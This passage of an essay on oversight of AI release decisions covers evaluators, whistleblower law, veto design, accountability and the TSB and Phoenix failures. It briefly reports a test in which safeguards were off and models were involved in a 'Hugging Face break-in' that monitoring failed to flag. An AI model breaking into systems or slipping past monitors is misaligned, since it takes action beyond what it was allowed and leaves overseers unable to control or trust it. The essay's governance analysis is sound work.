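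OpenAI replied the next day that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team". A spokesperson said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin added OpenAI's denial to the article and admitted that the outlet should have asked for comment before publishing.

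The two sides disagree mostly about wording, since both say that OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff. Constantin's main criticism was that no single team saw all of the work any more. The denial partly addresses this, because Jain can see all three areas, but an executive with many other duties may have less time than a dedicated team to look for combinations of risks.

The change may also have left worried researchers with one fewer senior person to take concerns to. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework lists the head of preparedness and the head of safety systems as two different people who can propose changes to the rules, and that separation is lost if the work of both now goes through one executive. Still, the new arrangement didn't prevent OpenAI from holding back a model two months later. Jain was the executive who explained publicly in September why GPT-6.1 Astra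 fell short.

### Reviewers from outside

In September 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI said of AI companies, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He thought published evaluations might not represent how companies had actually used their models, sometimes with safeguards off. Chan was arguing for outside assessment, which his employer promotes, but OpenAI has itself confirmed that it deliberately left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and that its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing.

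The arithmetic also supports him. If a developer's own reviewers all catch the same 30 per cent of defects, adding another who thinks like them leaves the total at 30 per cent. Adding one outsider who also catches 30 per cent, but independently of them, raises it to 51 per cent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that employ their own testers, so AI companies cannot dismiss the testers or control their pay and promotion. But the institutes depend on developers for much of what they learn, because they usually test a model by agreement with its developer, which largely controls their access and time. The British institute has no legal power to block a release.

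Other parts of a government may have that power, as the recall of Claude Fable 5 showed. A government can therefore have a very strong veto even when its technical reviewers only advise, though the veto doesn't guarantee a better decision.

The *embedded evaluators* that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept in September 2026 would address the information problem. With access similar to an employee's, they could read internal discussions, watch a model in daily use and hear from the engineer who thinks the tests were too short. Amodei's plan makes them inspectors. To influence a decision in time, they would also need a further right, such as the right to go directly to the board or to publish their findings before a launch.

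The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has long stationed examiners at the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study its supervision, and he found that staff were afraid to speak up and too deferential to the banks. People who spend years inside a company can come to share its assumptions without being bribed or threatened. AI companies could reduce the same risk among their evaluators by rotating them every year or so and paying them through a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company she inspects.

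### Protecting people who speak up

Outsiders and directors often depend on employees to tell them where to look. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the agreements became public. Under its 2025 framework, any employee can report a possible violation, and the company promises to track and investigate the report.

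Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred companies that build frontier models from punishing employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to a superior. The largest developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform officers and directors of the reports at least every quarter.

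The law helps more in an emergency than in an ordinary dispute about testing. Roughly, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. An engineer who thinks a week of tests is too short may find it hard to show that her worry meets that definition. A monthly update will also come too late if the launch is only days away.

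A protected channel also doesn't help if the person who receives the warning has already decided. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in reached top executives, but they needed to reach people with no stake in a release, such as Kolter's committee.

NASA's procedure is better suited to a launch, because managers hear formal dissents at the same meeting where they make the decision. An AI developer could do the same at every release review. The chair would ask for dissents, invite the dissenters to speak, and send the minutes to the directors before the model is released. This would have done little for Starliner's engineers in July 2024, when there was no decision to dissent from and some had concluded that objecting was pointless. A chair can reduce the risk that people reach that conclusion by asking the most junior people first and giving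 her own opinion last.

### Too many vetoes

One objection to having many vetoes is that the organisation will never launch anything. With the figures in the table, five vetoes would stop more than a fifth of all sound systems. OpenAI's rule against filibusters addresses a version of this problem, in which an advisory group blocks a release by never finishing its review. A time limit would solve it without taking away the group's power. If the reviewers haven't decided by the agreed day, the decision goes to the chief executive and the board committee, and the model stays on hold until they decide.

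Many vetoes can also make each reviewer less careful. If all five assume somebody else will catch the defect, and each one's chance of finding it falls from 30 to 10 per cent, together they stop a defective system only 41 per cent of the time. Each reviewer can also blame the other four if a launch they all approved goes wrong.

Starliner offers some support for this worry. People felt they had to attend every meeting of the mission's managers in case the big decision was made there. Charlie Precourt of NASA's safety panel said that for too long "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Safety Panel Calls NASA Out for Downplaying the Boeing Starliner Mess*. The panel blamed NASA for not declaring a mishap soon after docking, because a declaration would have put the safety office in charge of the investigation.

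The confusion over Starliner seems to have come more from unclear rules than from the number of people who could object. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* (Clark, 2025) reports that Precourt thought NASA should have treated the spacecraft as no-go for the crew unless engineers could show that the failures wouldn't recur. Many people instead believed that their job was to prove it safe. With a clear default, everyone would have known what would happen if the tests were inconclusive, however many organisations had a vote.

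A developer can keep most of the benefit of vetoes with fewer of them. Three independent reviewers who each catch 30 per cent of defects will together catch 66 per cent and, with the same false-alarm rate as before, stop 14 per cent of sound systems. Vetoes also work better when each covers only the reviewer's own field, so that a biologist can't block a release over cybersecurity, and when a reviewer who refuses has to say what evidence would change her mind. One named person should still make the final decision, so that nobody can use the reviewers to avoid responsibility for it.

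If no reviewer has objected in twenty releases, outsiders can't tell whether all twenty systems were sound or the reviewers had given up objecting. The developer can find out by hiding a known defect in the file for a practice review, then counting how many reviewers find it and how many of those report it in front of the executive who wants to launch.

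## Who answers for the decision afterwards

The person who makes the final decision may later have to explain it to a board, a regulator, a court or the public. *Accountability* is the expectation of having to justify oneself to someone who can reward or penalize. An executive may have to justify how she reached the decision, whatever happened next (*process accountability*), or answer for the result, however well she reasoned (*outcome accountability*).

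To blame someone is to judge that she acted badly, while liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or accept a penalty. A bank may be liable to compensate its customers for a computer failure that no employee could have foreseen, even though nobody deserves blame. An executive who ignores warnings and gets lucky deserves blame, but usually nobody has a legal claim against her.

Outcome accountability is easier to apply because everyone can see whether a launch failed. But when failures are rare, it is a slow way to find careless people. Suppose half of all executives are careful and 1 per cent of their launches fail, while the other half are careless and 5 per cent of theirs fail. After an executive has had ten successes in a row, the chance that she is careless falls only from 50 to about 40 per cent. If a company dismissed everyone after a first failure, one in six of the people it dismissed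 would be careful.

### When having to explain helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed psychological research on whether people decide better when they expect to justify themselves. They found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think hardest and most self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a reasonably well-informed audience with unknown views, a legitimate reason to ask, and an interest in both accuracy and how people reach a judgement.

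Each condition rules out a way to avoid thinking the decision through. People who know what the audience wants to hear can just agree with it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to put their effort into defending the choice. If the audience knows little about the subject, a confident manner may be enough to satisfy it.

An executive who reports to a chief executive who has announced a launch date fails at least two of these tests. She knows which answer he wants, and he cares more about the result than about her reasoning, so answering to him may make her judgement worse. She would probably think harder if she knew before testing began that she would have to explain her decision to informed outsiders whose preference she didn't know.

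Even answering to the right audience doesn't guarantee a better decision. In *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, Lerner and Tetlock (2003) warned that extra effort can make decisions worse, for instance when it leads people to give weight to irrelevant details. Hall (2015) lists other studies that linked accountability to wasted resources and flawed performance reviews. Much of this research took place in laboratories, where nobody's career was at stake, so it is a better guide to how an audience affects thinking than to the size of the effect at a launch review.

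### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People who try to judge how a decision was made may still be influenced by how it turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 to 3. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions.

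The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

Another experiment used gambles, so that participants had no reason to suspect the decision-maker of knowing more than they did. A man turned down a certain $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also gave a lower rating to a man who took the certain $200 if they learned that the gamble would have paid off. The first experiment had a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 participants and found the bias again.

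According to Baron and Hershey, investigators can sometimes treat an outcome as evidence about the decision that led to it. People who know only that a space shuttle exploded can reasonably suspect a bad decision. The outcome stops being evidence only when investigators know everything the decision-maker knew. Executives who want a fair hearing after a failure therefore have a good reason to keep a complete record, although careless ones have a good reason not to.

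### TSB's new banking platform

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its 5.2 million customers from a computer system run by its former owner to a new one built by SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish parent company. Up to 1.9 million people could not bank online, some for weeks, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. The failure cost the bank £330 million.

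TSB had planned the move for November 2017 but had to replan it that September. Nine days into the replanning, before it knew how long the work would take, it announced publicly that it would move in early 2018. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), the new plan also quickly fell behind. TSB kept to it by running tests in parallel that it had meant to run one after another, and by postponing some banking functions until after the move.

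Around the end of February, TSB also narrowed a test of how the two data centres would cope together under heavy use. It treated this as a purely technical matter and decided it outside the proper committee, so nobody reported the risk to the board. The Financial Conduct Authority thought the full test would probably have found the fault that later cut customers off. The test was even more important because TSB could not return to the old system once the move was complete.

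TSB asked a law firm, Slaughter and May, to review what had happened. The lawyers accepted that the board had asked some pertinent questions but listed "common sense challenges" that it had not put to executives. For example, the board had not asked why TSB should expect to be ready only four months late when parts of the work were seven months behind. The board also knew of only about 800 defects, but there were more than 2,000.

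TSB (2019) disagreed with parts of the review, pointing out that the board had relied on nine dress rehearsals and early transfers, a trial with more than 1,600 employees, and assurances from executives and suppliers. Paul Pester, the former chief executive, told the BBC that SABIS had tested only one of the two data centres and that the board never knew. The directors could not have asked about a shortened test they did not know about, but they could have compared four months with seven, which might have led them to what they had not been told.

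Two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million in December 2022. Four months later one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after a 30 per cent discount for settling (*Final Notice*, 2023). He had assured the board that SABIS was ready, relying on a letter in which SABIS partly described what it hoped and expected rather than what it had finished. He didn't attach the letter, and it was not in the board's papers. The Bank of England, which the regulator is part of, faulted him for not properly considering whether to investigate further before he gave that assurance.

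The regulator could hold Abarca responsible because British rules require each senior manager at a bank to have a written statement of responsibilities, and his covered the move and the relationship with SABIS. The regulator also acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the move the year before.

The regulator penalised Abarca for his conduct, so this was process accountability. But it investigated because the move had failed. If the two data centres had happened to match, the same letter and assurance would probably have gone unquestioned, and Abarca would have learned that such letters are good enough.

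### Canada's Phoenix pay system

The decision to launch Phoenix, a pay system for 290,000 Canadian government employees, was considerably worse, and the people who made it suffered less for it.

According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government had approved a budget of 155 million Canadian dollars for Phoenix, but in 2012 IBM, the contractor, estimated the cost at 274 million. The three executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the one that handled back pay, rather than ask for more money. Auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions that the launch required and found 30 missing. A fifth of the rest had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them.

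The executives had planned a trial with one department to find out whether the system was ready. In June 2015 they cancelled the trial because the system had major defects and they had no time to reschedule without delaying the launch.

Phoenix had 11 committees whose members could have objected, but one of the three executives, or someone who reported to one, chaired 10 of them. The executives also hired a firm to review whether the system was ready, then approved the firm's questions and interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The firm concluded that Phoenix was ready, despite serious concerns in its own findings.

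Gartner, a consultancy that the executives had not hired, reached a different conclusion. On 11 February 2016 it recommended starting Phoenix in a few departments and running the old system alongside it. Fourteen departments and agencies had already raised significant concerns. On 18 February, six days before Phoenix went live, the executives told their deputy minister, the department's most senior official, that everything was ready. They did not mention Gartner's warnings or the other serious problems they knew about.

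An IBM manager later testified that the executives had told her they couldn't wait because the old system's pay advisers had already received notice (House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, *Report 1, Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System*, 2018). The government had begun to dismiss the people who could run the old system before it knew whether it would still need them.

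In April 2017, about half of the employees had errors in their cheques on a single payday. The government expected about $2.2 billion in unplanned spending instead of savings of $70 million a year.

The Auditor General of Canada called the decision to launch "unreasonable according to the information available at the time". That is the right standard. It reduces outcome bias but doesn't eliminate it, since the auditors knew by then about the unpaid employees. But their best evidence doesn't depend on hindsight, because the cancelled trial, the failed tests and Gartner's report all came before the launch.

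The three executives lost their performance pay for that year. The committee was "appalled and angry" to learn that they had faced no other consequence, and it asked the government to look for ways to improve accountability for gross mismanagement.

One reason for the difference from TSB is that the British regulators were independent of the bank and had the legal power to fine it. A Canadian department would have to pay a fine with taxpayers' money. Another reason is that nobody at Phoenix had recorded the decision. The auditors had to infer from the project's approval documents that the three executives had "in effect" made it. It was also hard to hold any one deputy minister responsible for the whole project, because three had served in succession over its seven years.

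### What the law asks of AI developers

AI laws mostly require developers to disclose how they manage risk. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they consider risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of those assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators.

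After release, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 puts these duties on the company. It requires neither a named executive's signature on the release decision nor an outside audit. The attorney general can sue a developer for misleading the public about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework, but not for an unwise launch. A company that wrote a weak framework, followed it and reported honestly would comply even if it released a model it should have held back.

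New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, keep technical documentation for the authorities and report serious incidents, whether or not they sign the code of practice. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can therefore in effect reverse a developer's decision to release a model, though it doesn't approve models beforehand.

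The penalties differ even more in size. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about every 26 minutes, so the fine will not influence a release date by itself. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, 3 per cent is about 11 days of revenue, comparable to what a short delay might cost.

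The Associated Press reported that the White House Accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On paper, the accord comes closer to overseeing the launch decision than SB 53 does, because an auditor who can question staff may learn things that no company would publish. But a company can ignore the accord without breaking the law. When the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market, it used export controls.

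These rules are too new to have much of an enforcement record. New York's law has not taken effect, the Commission's power to fine AI developers is four months old, and SB 53 is in its first year. Enforcement can also be slow; the British regulators took more than four years to fine TSB.

Audits will help only if the auditor can see what the decision-maker saw. At Phoenix, an auditor who checked only for compliance with procedure would have found 11 committees and a favourable outside review.

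### What a decision record should contain

A useful record lets a stranger reconstruct the decision without relying on anyone's memory. It can be short. Almost every part of such a record was missing at TSB, at Phoenix, or at both.

| Part of the record | What an AI developer would write down | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence seen | Test results, the tests that staff skipped or shortened, and who ran them | TSB's board never saw the letter from SABIS |
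| Criteria | Each pass mark, when the company set it, and the result | Canadian officials couldn't explain how they had calculated some readiness scores |
| Waivers | Each criterion not met, the reason for proceeding, and an expiry date | Someone reduced TSB's data-centre test without telling the board |
| Dissent | Objections in the objectors' own words, with a reply | The papers for Canada's deputy minister left out every significant problem the executives knew about |
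| Names | Who decided, who advised, and who could have stopped it | Nobody signed for Phoenix |
| Date and version | The exact model tested, and when | SABIS wrote its letter 12 days before it finished the tests |

The executive should sign the record before the launch, and someone outside her control should keep a copy that she can't alter. Otherwise she may revise it after a failure, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone, because hindsight changes what people remember expecting.

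The executive who makes the decision should write down her estimate of the chance of a serious failure. The outcome of one launch shows little about whether her estimate was accurate, since a launch with a 2 per cent risk can fail. But if she gives 2 per cent for each of 50 launches and 6 of them fail, her estimates are far too low. For much rarer failures, the company would have to score her estimates of something more common, such as the number of serious defects found in the first month.

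A company can also use its records to limit outcome bias. It could show reviewers the records of ten past launches without saying how they turned out, and ask which should have gone ahead. Reviewers will recognise the famous failures, so this works best with launches that nobody remembers. The review should also include decisions to hold, because a company that reviews only its launches won't learn whether it is too cautious.

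One drawback of a written record is that people may write it for a future judge rather than for their colleagues. If a lawyer reviews every sentence, the record will be long, cautious and nearly useless. A standard form that requires a few facts leaves less room for this than a free-form essay.

### If people hide problems

The most serious objection to personal penalties is that they discourage people from reporting problems. An engineer may not put a warning in writing if she knows it could end her manager's career, and the manager may prefer not to ask. Slaughter and May's *Boardroom Essential* describes how staff play down problems as they report them upwards, turning red flags to amber, until the board no longer has an accurate picture.

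Aviation handles ordinary mistakes well. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so it can't punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration can, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This gives pilots a reason to report hazards, and everyone else learns about them.

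The protection for pilots who report their mistakes doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and it fits a release decision badly for other reasons too. Thousands of pilots make the same mistake, so a report with the names removed could have come from any of them, but only a few companies train frontier models, and colleagues could probably identify who wrote a report about an unreleased one. Misreading an altitude is also unintentional, whereas an executive who cancels a trial to meet a release date chooses to do so, and a promise of immunity would protect that choice along with the report.

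Confidential reporting works well for the engineers, testers and contractors who notice problems, but poorly for whoever makes the final decision. Light penalties don't guarantee openness. The Phoenix executives left out serious problems when they briefed their deputy minister, although they turned out to have very little to fear.

A developer can reduce the conflict by penalising concealment rather than failure. Suppose a manager discovers a problem that has a 20 per cent chance of causing a visible failure, and reporting it would bring delay and embarrassment as bad for her as a 10-unit penalty. If investigators look only after a failure and uncover the concealment half the time, she faces a 10 per cent chance of being penalised for hiding the problem, so the penalty has to exceed 100 units before reporting it is in her interest. If a good decision record means that investigators always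 uncover the concealment, that chance rises to 20 per cent and the penalty only has to exceed 50 units.

Penalizing concealment only after a failure stops working when failure is very unlikely. With a one in 1,000 chance of failure, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000 units even if concealment were always detected afterwards. No company or court could make every manager who kept quiet lose a thousand times what they would have lost by reporting. The alternative is to audit launches at random, including those that went well. If auditors pick one launch in four and reliably find what people concealed, a penalty of just over 40 units is enough, however rare failure is.
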